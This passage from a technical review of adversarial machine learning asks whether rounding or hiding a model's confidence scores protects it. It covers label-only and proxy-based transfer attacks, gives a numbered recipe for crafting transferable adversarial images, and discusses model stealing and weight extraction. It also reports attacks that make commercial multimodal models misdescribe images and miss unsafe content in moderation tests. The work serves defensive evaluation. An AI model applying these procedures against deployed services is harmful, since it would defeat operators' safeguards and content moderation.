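A perfectly reversed gradient would be at 180 degrees to the true one, and any angle above 90 degrees would lead the attacker away from the decision boundary. Javeri and colleagues measured average angles between 24.5 and 84.4 degrees for ten ImageNet photographs, with many near 50. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the overall average was about 25 to 28 degrees. Following the apparent gradient would therefore usually still reduce the true margin, but less efficiently. At 50 degrees, a short step reduces the margin 64% as much as an equally short step along the true gradient,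 and at 27 degrees, 89% as much.

The paper's theory of random search leads to a similar conclusion. For very short steps, the chance that an attacker wrongly accepts or rejects a change is the angle divided by 180 degrees. That is 28% at 50 degrees and 15% at 27 degrees, compared with 50% for random guessing. The guaranteed error rate falls as the steps get longer.

These moderate angles don't easily explain such a large drop in success rates. AAA's angles were much smaller, close to zero on the ImageNet photographs, yet AAA gave better protection against Square Attack on the vision transformer. Perhaps both defences work mainly by creating false low points where the search gets stuck, as AAA does by design. If so, a method for escaping them could help an attacker more than a better estimate of the gradient.

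Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. One averaged ten answers to each query, and the other was Pendulum.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

The comparison judges each defence by the more successful attack in its row, which puts Gradient Confusion Defense ahead. But both attacks did worse against it than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of photographs. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help against this defence because it always gives the same answer to the same image, so repeating each query ten times leaves only 100 useful queries out of 1,000. Pendulum exploits AAA's repeating bands, which Gradient Confusion Defense doesn't have. Even against AAA, Pendulum's successful attacks took more than 2,000 queries on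 average when the limit allowed it, so a test capped at 1,000 misses much of what it can do.

A proper adaptive attack would be based on how the defence chooses its scores. Nobody has published one yet, but the defence is only two months old. AAA's sine version also looked robust until other researchers designed an attack for it.

Honest users receive the same distorted scores. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes to all the scores for each photograph. The average total was 0.58 for Gradient Confusion Defense, 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.11 for input noise. Gradient Confusion Defense's average exceeded its stated limit of 0.5, and its maximum was 1.25, probably because the service rescales the scores and repairs the label after the optimiser has applied the limit.

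A total change of 0.58 means 0.29 of the probability has moved between classes, so a score of 0.90 could become 0.61. Rounding to one decimal never changes a score by more than 0.05. Where people rely on the confidence of each answer, the operator might do better to return no score than one this misleading.

### What an attacker gains by using only labels

AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense leave the label unchanged, so an attacker who ignores the scores faces the undefended model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence "neither helps nor harms" in this setting. Chen, Huang and colleagues also accept that AAA doesn't stop label-only attacks, but they consider such attacks too inefficient to matter in practice.

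The evidence comes from one label-only attack, RamBo, on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. With 2,500 queries and a limit of 1.5 on the overall change to each image, RamBo reduced accuracy only from 94.8% to 94.1%, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.3%. With the limit raised to 2.5, RamBo reduced accuracy to 10.4%. So RamBo is slow under tight limits, but other label-only attacks are much faster.

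*RayS* (2020), which introduced the label-only attack of that name, reports a success rate of 99.8% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The attack used a median of 296 queries. The paper's experiments also show why label-only attacks are useful for testing defences. One specially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 57.9% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack tested, but only 42.5% under RayS with 40,000 queries. The white-box attackers had the weights but followed misleading gradients, whereas RayS didn't use gradients.

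An attacker facing AAA does better by switching to an attack that uses only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues tested Square Attack on the same type of ImageNet classifier as in the RayS experiment, with the same limit and budget. Square Attack succeeded on every photograph when there was no defence, after an average of 74 queries, but on only 57.2% with the sine version of AAA. RayS needed an average of 574 queries, about eight times as many as Square Attack on the undefended model, but it succeeded 99.8% of the time, and AAA would not have changed that rate.

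## Can a proxy model make the target's scores unnecessary?

A proxy model often makes the target's scores unnecessary when the target is an ordinary image classifier. An attacker can craft an adversarial example on public models without any scores from the target, and the best current methods fool most undefended classifiers on the first try. These methods do much worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, when the permitted change to the image is small, or when the developer has trained the target to resist adversarial examples.

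### Why one change fools several models

An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one the attacker crafted it on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to brittle patterns in the data, which help a model predict the label but can be altered by a small change to the image. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of foxes. Two classifiers trained separately on such photographs will probably both learn to use the texture, so an attacker who alters it to fool one will often fool the other.

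*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes measurements in which two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other, on average, than the inputs were to either one. A change that pushes a photograph well past one model's boundary is therefore likely to cross the other's. According to *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), adversarial examples also transfer better between models with similar architectures.

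However, adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), more than 60% of them transferred between two simple classifiers of handwritten digits, one linear and one quadratic. The researchers then altered the training data so that the two models learned different features. Both models still had adversarial examples, but different ones, and to fool both, an attacker had to combine the image changes that fooled each one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples hardly transfer between models trained for different objectives, such as predicting labels and filling in hidden parts of an image.

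The proxy doesn't have to match the target very closely. In the cat example, an attacker who knew every sign could lower the margin by 0.47 under a limit of 8/255, but needed to lower it by only 0.32. Each wrong sign cancels out a right one, so the attack still works if the proxy gives the right sign for about 84% of the input numbers. Under a limit of 16/255, which many transfer studies use, 67% is enough. An estimate from 1,000 label-only probes of the target gets only about 53% of the signs right.

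### Crafting an example without the target

A typical transfer attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker downloads several public models that do a similar job to the target, preferably with different architectures.
2. They run the image through each model and use the weights to calculate the gradient of its loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less sure of the correct label.
3. They combine the models, most simply by averaging their losses.
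4. They add the new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones, known as momentum, and move every input number a small step according to the sign of the result.
5. They pull any number that has passed the limit back to it and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, they save the image and submit it to the target.

If *L* is the loss, *x* the current image and α the step size, step 4 is:

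*g*ₙₑw = μ*g*ₒₗd + ∇*L* / ‖∇*L*‖₁

*x*ₙₑw = *x* + α sign(*g*ₙₑw)

Here μ sets how quickly earlier gradients fade. Dividing by ‖∇*L*‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes, puts each round's gradient on the same scale.

Momentum helps because an attack can fit the quirks of its proxy too closely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same attack without momentum fooled its ResNet-50 proxy on 99.6% of images but a VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Adding momentum raised the VGG-16 figure to 57.9%. Many newer attacks also calculate the gradient on resized, rotated or rearranged copies of the image, since a change that works on all of these is more likely to work on another model.

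The attacker doesn't use the target until the last step, so its operator could round the scores, hide them, add noise to them or replace them with misleading ones, and the attacker would still submit the same file. Saving the image also does little damage to the attack, because it shifts each value by at most half a brightness level, while a limit of 16/255 allows changes of up to 16 levels.

### Gradient masking

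A defence can hide the gradient an attacker would follow, for instance by rounding pixel values before classification. Small changes to the image then usually have no effect on the output, so the measured gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Larger changes can still alter the label, and a proxy without the defence can help the attacker find them. The proxy's gradient is still usable and often points towards the target's decision boundary too.

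By 2018, researchers had shown that attackers could get past defences that hide or distort gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) did so by training a proxy on the target's labels. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) studied models trained on adversarial examples made in a single step. Training had distorted the models' local gradients, so the models resisted direct single-step attacks but remained vulnerable to examples transferred from other models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven relied on hidden or distorted gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, often by substituting an approximate gradient for the missing one.

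Later defences did not do much better. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine of them on small images, using attacks that included proxies trained on the labels the defended models returned. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

Rounding a model's outputs has much the same effect as masking on an attacker who sees only the scores, and a proxy gets around both for the same reason.

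Masking inside a model can make a weak model look strong, even to a tester who has the weights. Rounding happens after the model has finished, so anyone with the weights can still calculate the true gradient. The defences that failed in 2018 were also supposed to make models robust, whereas MITRE and OWASP recommend rounding only to make attacks harder. Those failures therefore don't show that rounding never slows an attacker, but they explain why it fails against one with a good proxy.

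### Transfer rates between classifiers

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. In most tests, they used a single ResNet-50 proxy to alter 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with changes limited to 16/255, and submitted each altered photograph once. The table shows how often selected attacks succeeded. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the proxy, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers. DiffPure uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it.

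| Goal and attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label: no momentum | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Any wrong label: momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Any wrong label: MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| Any wrong label: OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |
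| Targeted: Logit | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Targeted: Everywhere | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Targeted: L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

MEF searches for changes that keep working when the image shifts slightly, while OPS calculates gradients under many random transformations and disturbances. OPS succeeded on an average of 96.5% of photographs across the benchmark's seven undefended targets, compared with 19.6% for the attack without momentum. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can therefore usually succeed with one proxy and one submission, at least under this fairly generous limit.

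Differences in architecture between the proxy and the target matter most for the simpler attacks. With momentum alone, attacks built on the ResNet-50 proxy succeeded 37% to 58% of the time on other convolutional networks but only 15% to 28% of the time on transformers. Attacking four convolutional proxies at once raised the success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. OPS achieved higher rates than these with a single proxy.

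Targeted attacks did worse, but L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, still succeeded on 41.5% to 93.6% of photographs, depending on the undefended model. Against the adversarially trained classifier, OPS succeeded on 45.2%, while no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%. This result is odd, because OPS succeeded on only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

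The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, including mistakes a model would have made anyway. This matters most for the adversarially trained classifier, which even the weakest attacks seem to fool about 40% of the time. Most of those errors probably weren't caused by the attack.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) avoids this problem by giving error rates before and after each attack. The researchers ran nine attacks in a study of 181 models, with tighter limits of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The next table converts their results into the approximate share of images that the targets classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Most of the "defended" models come from adversarial training or similar methods.

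| Proxy and target | ImageNet: average attack | ImageNet: best attack | CIFAR-10: average attack | CIFAR-10: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy, undefended target | 44% | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Ordinary proxy, defended target | 2% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Defended proxy, defended target | 6% | 11% | 10% | 20% |

The smaller limit cut success on undefended ImageNet models to about half, and nearly all the attacks failed against defended models. Matching the proxy to the target helped, but even the best matched attack failed on at least 80% of images. The defended proxy's robustness made little consistent difference. Fenaux and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations used only ordinary proxies, which made defended models look safer than they are.

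A defended proxy is usually a poor choice against an ordinary target, although a slightly robust one may help. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that targeted attacks transferred much better to standard classifiers when the proxy was slightly robust, but that more robust proxies lost this advantage.

Models lose some accuracy in gaining this resistance, as they do with other defences that change their decisions. In Fenaux and colleagues' collection, defended ImageNet models correctly classified an average of 71.7% of ordinary photographs, compared with 75.8% for undefended models.

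### Making commercial models misdescribe a picture

Multimodal language models accept pictures and answer in words, so there may be no class scores to round. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made ten commercial models of this kind misdescribe pictures. They crafted the images without querying those models, using as proxies three public versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions.

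Nie and colleagues paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated target picture. They changed the photograph over 300 steps until the three proxies represented it much like the target picture and its captions. Their attack compared several late layers of each proxy, while earlier attacks compared only the final layer. It also switched off random parts of the proxies at each step and favoured changes that worked about equally well on all three. Crafting one image took about four minutes on a single graphics card.

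The commercial model described both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. With a limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of photographs. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. An earlier attack with the same three proxies averaged 36.2%, which means much of the improvement came from the method rather than from better proxies.

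The limit and the number of proxies both made a large difference. On six of the commercial models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at a limit of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. With a single proxy at 16/255, it was 60.0%.

Descriptions with a similarity score above 0.5 may only partly match the target, but the attack also worked in tests with definite answers. The six models' average accuracy on questions about the pictures fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. In a content moderation test, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the original unsafe images but 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, detection fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help.

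Ordinary image classifiers seem to be worse proxies for these models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) used three of them to attack five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest earlier attack lowered the average share of correct classifications only from 79.2% to 56.8%, and the paper's own method cut it by over 9% more. CLIP may be a better proxy because it learned to connect pictures with language, as did the image-processing parts of commercial models. That would fit the finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly between models with different training objectives. However, the two studies used different target models and goals.

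*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports weaker direct transfer to commercial models, and compensates by using several proxies and varied copies of each image. The choice of proxies therefore matters more when attacking these models than when attacking ordinary classifiers, but the attacks don't need the target's scores.

### Correcting the proxy with a few queries

When a transferred example fails, the attacker can use the target's outputs to improve it. In a hybrid attack, the attacker uses the proxy to find possible changes to the image, then tests them with a few queries to the target. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) added the proxy's gradient to the random directions of a score-based attack. Their formula gives the proxy's direction more weight when it appears more accurate.

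Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, made the search much smaller. They attacked 20 public classifiers at once and adjusted only how much each one counted:

*x*(*w*) = the image within the limit that minimises Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *L*ᵢ measures how far proxy *i* is from giving the wrong label the attacker wants, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The attacker first crafts an image using equal weights and submits it to the target. If it fails, they craft two more images, one with a slightly higher weight for one proxy and one with a slightly lower weight. They submit both, keep the weights that brought the target closer to the wanted label, and move on to the next proxy. The search therefore covers 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values.

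In targeted tests on three ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, this attack needed an average of 1.8 to 3.0 queries and succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of photographs. Two earlier hybrid attacks needed 70 to 101 queries and succeeded on 85% to 95%. Much of the reduction in queries came from transfer alone. On VGG-19, the first image succeeded 54% of the time, and further queries raised the success rate to 96%.

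Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, using 100 photographs and a limit of 12/255. They changed the top label on 91% of them with an average of 2.9 queries. Any change of top label counted, which may include harmless ones such as a switch to a near-synonym. Even so, they used far fewer queries than the few hundred Brunner and colleagues needed for their 2019 demonstration on the same service.

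The method compares two candidate images by their scores, so rounding the scores could hide a small difference between them. Cai and colleagues also tried a version that needs only labels from the target. They ran the search against a public VGG-19, saved the images it produced along the way, and submitted them to the target one by one until it returned the label they wanted. On 100 photographs, this fooled five of six classifiers almost every time. Against the sixth, a vision transformer unlike most of the proxies, the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63% by the end of the sequence.

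### Proxy-guided attacks that see only labels

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the target's labels to correct the proxy as well as to recognise success. Like RayS, its attack looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. At each step, the attacker uses the proxy to estimate which change of direction would shorten that distance, then measures how well the change works by bisection on the real target. The attacker does the same for one direction combined from many random probes and weights the two by how well they work, so a bad estimate from the proxy gets little weight.

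Ma and colleagues derive how much this should help. Let α be the cosine between the proxy's gradient and the true one, *q* the number of random probes and *d* the number of dimensions. When *q* is large but still much smaller than *d*, the average squared cosine of the combined estimate is approximately:

α² + (1 − α²) × 2*q*/(π*d*)

Suppose the attacker sends 200 random probes of the cat photograph. Without a proxy, the gradient estimate has a cosine of about 0.029 with the true gradient. Adding a proxy whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true one raises this to 0.104. Random probes alone would have to number about 2,600 to match that. Measuring along the proxy's gradient takes some extra bisection queries, but far fewer than that.

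The next table shows the results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs when any wrong label counts as a success. Each figure is the average of the typical (root-mean-square) change to an input number, so smaller is better for the attacker. The attack without a proxy is Sign-OPT, which the new method extends. The first proxy is always ResNet-50. For both transformer targets, the second proxy is ConViT, which is also a transformer.

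| Target | Proxies | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 0.096 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| ResNet-101 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Swin | None | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Swin | 1 | 0.179 | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Swin | 2 | 0.106 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
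| Swin | 5 | 0.097 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| ViT | None | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| ViT | 1 | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| ViT | 2 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Against ResNet-101, the attack with one closely related proxy made smaller changes after 2,000 queries than Sign-OPT did after 5,000. The same proxy helped much less against the transformers, and on ViT it no longer helped by 5,000 queries. Adding ConViT as a second proxy restored most of the reduction in queries, so withholding the scores doesn't remove the benefit of a proxy if the attacker has a suitable one.

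The benefit was less consistent in targeted attacks. With the better of Ma and colleagues' two methods, using two proxies reduced the average change after 8,000 queries by 40% on Inception-v4 but by only 13% on ViT.

Starting with an example that already fools the proxy can work better when the query budget is small. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* does this, then follows the proxy's gradients until progress stalls, and then switches to random probes like those of HopSkipJump. When Ma and colleagues ran this attack on ViT with ConViT as the proxy, the average change after 1,000 queries was 0.033, a quarter of Sign-OPT's.

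All of these attacks need a model that resembles the target. Such models are easy to find for ImageNet classifiers, because many are public and trained on the same photographs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of suitable models could be a problem for other tasks. A bank's fraud detector or a hospital's private scan classifier may have no close public equivalent, so an attacker might have to train a proxy on the target's outputs.

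## Do coarse answers prevent an attacker from copying the model?

An attacker can still train a rough copy of a classifier from coarse answers, and that copy is often good enough for crafting adversarial examples. Recovering a network's exact weights is much harder without precise scores, because the standard method relies on very small differences between outputs.

An attacker may try to copy a model's behaviour or recover its exact weights. A behavioural copy gives the same answers as the target on most inputs, even if its internal structure differs. Exact recovery means working out the target's own weights, apart from differences that don't affect its answers, such as the order of the neurons. An attacker who wants adversarial examples usually needs only a behavioural copy, because adversarial examples transfer between models with similar decision boundaries.

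### Training a copy on labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained copies using only labels from the target. This is the attack on masked gradients mentioned in the previous section, which appeared at a conference in 2017. The attacker collects a small set of images, asks the target to label them and trains a first copy. They then make a new image from each old one:

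new image = *x* + λ × sign(slopes of the copy's score for the target's label)

Here *x* is the old image and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy's output changes quickly in this direction, so the target's label for the new image helps correct the copy's decision boundary. The attacker gets the target's labels for the new images, retrains the copy on the whole set and repeats. Each round doubles the number of images. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the copies failed to learn.

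The first target was a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained the model automatically and returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, which took 6,400 queries. The copy labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples crafted on it fooled the target. Starting from 150 standard test images, which would take 9,600 queries with the same six doublings, raised the success rate to 84.24%.

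Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, copying them with logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. After 800 queries, their adversarial examples fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. With a method of choosing images that needs fewer queries, they raised the rate for Google to 97.72% after 2,000 queries. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers did not use them.

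The permitted change in these tests was 0.3 per pixel, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255. In a test on a local model, raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the success rate from 22% to 85%. The attack was also a single step along the sign of the gradient, a much weaker method than current transfer attacks. The experiments show that labels are enough to train a useful copy, but the success rates don't apply to photographs with tighter limits.

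Changing the target model itself made more difference than hiding its scores. Papernot and colleagues trained a local target model on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3. Only 1.31% of the adversarial examples crafted on a copy, with changes up to the same limit, then fooled the target.

The attacker has to build the copy only once and can then use it on any number of images. Papernot and colleagues crafted 10,000 adversarial examples from each copy, so even 6,400 queries came to less than one per example. A label-only attack that queries the target separately for each image would have needed hundreds of thousands of queries or more.

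### Copying from rounded confidences

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured how much confidence scores help. The clearest case is logistic regression with two classes, where the model multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the total into a probability *p*. The attacker can reverse the last step:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + β

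Each query gives one linear equation. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 precise answers are enough to solve for all the weights.

With rounding, the attacker knows only a range for the left-hand side of each equation. A returned score of 0.50 puts it between −0.02 and 0.02, which is still narrow, but a score of 0.99 puts it anywhere between 4.2 and 5.3. The attacker can compensate by choosing inputs that score near 0.5 and by collecting more equations than there are unknowns.

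Tramèr and colleagues rounded the outputs of logistic regression models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the copies. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but still far better than copies trained on labels alone with the same number of queries.

Labels alone also worked, at a higher price:

- For logistic regression with two classes, an average of 827 queries produced copies that agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs. An older method that searches along the decision boundary needed about 2,050, or 50 times as many as solving the equations.
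- With several classes, an average of 26,000 queries gave over 99.9% agreement. Precise scores gave similar or better copies with a hundredth of the queries.
- For small neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test data.

An attacker may still be able to afford 100 times as many queries. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and cost seven cents when the service returned scores. The label-only attack needed 65,000 queries for a model of this size, which would have cost $6.50 at the same price per query.

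Rounding did more to protect decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. The attacker uses the confidence score to tell the tree's end points apart, and rounding makes different end points look the same. For most of the classification trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Rounding protected two other trees much less, and did not weaken the attack on them until the scores had only two decimals.

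Other aspects of a service can matter as much as its scores. BigML, which hosted the trees, accepted inputs with missing values and listed the features the tree had used. With this extra information, Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree for tax data perfectly in 29,609 queries instead of 101,057.

### Why exact recovery needs the last digits

Exact recovery attacks usually target ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron passes on its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink is where one neuron switches on or off. The change in slope at a kink depends on that neuron's weights, so an attacker who measures the change along every input direction can work out the weights up to a common factor.

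Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this into a practical attack. To find and measure a kink, the attacker compares three outputs:

*f*(*x* + *h*) + *f*(*x* − *h*) − 2*f*(*x*)

The result is zero on a straight piece, and at a kink it equals the step *h* times the change in slope. The step has to be tiny so that no other neuron switches within it. If *h* is 0.000001 and the slope changes by 0.4, the result is 0.0000004. Rounding to six decimals can change each output by up to 0.0000005, which is more than the result itself.

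With 64-bit outputs, the attack used around 3 million queries to recover a network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) extended the approach to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, again using full outputs.

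Many models never produce such precise outputs. In the common 16-bit format, numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) therefore treats these attacks as inapplicable to the larger 16-bit networks it studies. To work around this limit, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) replaces the tiny steps with curve fitting. The attacker trains a network twice as wide as the target's hidden layer, then uses the trained network's kinks as first guesses for the target's. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, get better estimates at 64, 32 and 16 bits by using all of the network's outputs together instead of one.

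### Rounding against an attacker who expects it

The most direct test of rounding as a defence against exact recovery is *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 student report for an MIT course. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja first ran the 2020 attack against small networks with rounded outputs, then designed their own attack.

The new attack uses long probes instead of tiny ones, which is also how an attacker can estimate gradients from rounded scores. It works especially well on ReLU networks because they are exactly linear between kinks, the points where the slope changes abruptly, so a longer probe adds no error until it reaches one. The attacker lengthens the probe until the output has moved by at least 64 rounding steps, which keeps the error in the slope below about 1.6%. The attacker also checks that the output at the midpoint lies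 on a straight line between the outputs at the ends, and shortens the probe if it doesn't. Comparing the slopes on either side of a kink then reveals the weights.

| Rounding | Size of one step | 2020 attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.0000000005 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 bits | 0.000002 | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 18 bits | 0.000008 | not tested | 5 of 6 |
| 16 bits | 0.00003 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
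| 8 bits | 0.008 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

Without effective rounding, the 2020 attack succeeded in eight of nine runs. Rounding to 32 bits stopped it while changing the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. The new attack overcame rounding as coarse as roughly the fifth decimal place. With coarser rounding, a probe long enough to cover several rounding steps usually runs into a kink, where the network's slope changes abruptly. More queries didn't help. On the largest network, the attack still failed at 8 bits after 47.8 million queries.

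Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to 8 bits is safe, but one of their results contradicts this. On a network with two hidden layers, the attack produced a copy with an average error of about 11% at 8 bits, and failed only at 4 bits. This result comes from a single run. The networks were tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters. A run counted as a success if the average error was below 50%, so some of the "recovered" networks were only rough copies. The study is good evidence that very fine rounding fails against an adapted attack, but weak evidence that any particular setting is safe. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites the study in concluding that limited output precision doesn't generally prevent exact recovery.

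An operator might show users one or two decimals, which is about as coarse as 8-bit output or coarser. Such rounding probably keeps today's attacks from copying most networks exactly. It does much less to stop someone who only wants a copy that behaves like the original.

### Exact recovery from labels

Even a bare label contains information about the weights, because the decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find the boundary by bisection, follow it to a bend and measure its direction on both sides. They can work out a neuron's weights, except for their scale and sign, by combining measurements from many bends caused by that neuron. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and move on to the next.

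Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found how to determine the missing signs from bends already collected, without further queries. They then used only output labels to recover four networks trained on small pictures of digits or clothes. The table compares two of these results with those of the 2020 attack, which used full outputs.

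| What the attacker sees | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit output | 1 layer of 32 neurons | about 25,000 | 600,000 |
| 64-bit output | 1 layer of 128 neurons | about 100,000 | 3 million |
| Label only | 4 layers of 16 neurons | about 13,500 | 5.3 billion |
| Label only | 6 layers of 16 neurons | about 14,000 | 106 billion |

The smaller label-only attack used nearly 9,000 times as many queries as the attack in the first row, on a network with about half as many parameters, though the network was also deeper, which accounts for some of the difference. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per query, the attack in the first row would cost about $60 and the one in the last row about $10.6 million. Withholding scores is therefore a strong economic barrier to exact recovery, but it multiplies the cost of copying the model's behaviour by at most about 100.

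The recovered networks gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of random inputs. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit arbitrary numbers as inputs, and that the model runs in high-precision arithmetic. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would make it much harder to locate the boundary precisely enough.

Some earlier results appear to cover far larger networks. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports an attack that takes several hours on one processor core for 100,000 parameters, but its running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) avoids that exponential growth and reports recovering nearly a million parameters of a CIFAR-10 network. However, Ito and colleagues point out that the experiments on this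 trained network read some quantities directly from inside the model, which a real attacker couldn't do. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that finding inputs where it switches gets exponentially harder with depth. They proposed recovering such neurons from their effect on later layers.

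Researchers are extending these methods to other networks. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered both the architecture and the weights of small convolutional networks from either full outputs or labels alone. With full outputs, recovering a network with two convolutional layers took about 1.5 million queries.

### Restoring the hidden scores of a language model

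An attacker can sometimes use another feature of the service to recover scores the operator withholds. A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token, or piece of a word, that could come next, but a service typically returns log-probabilities for only the top few. Some services have let users add a bias to the logit of any token, for example to stop the model from using a particular word.

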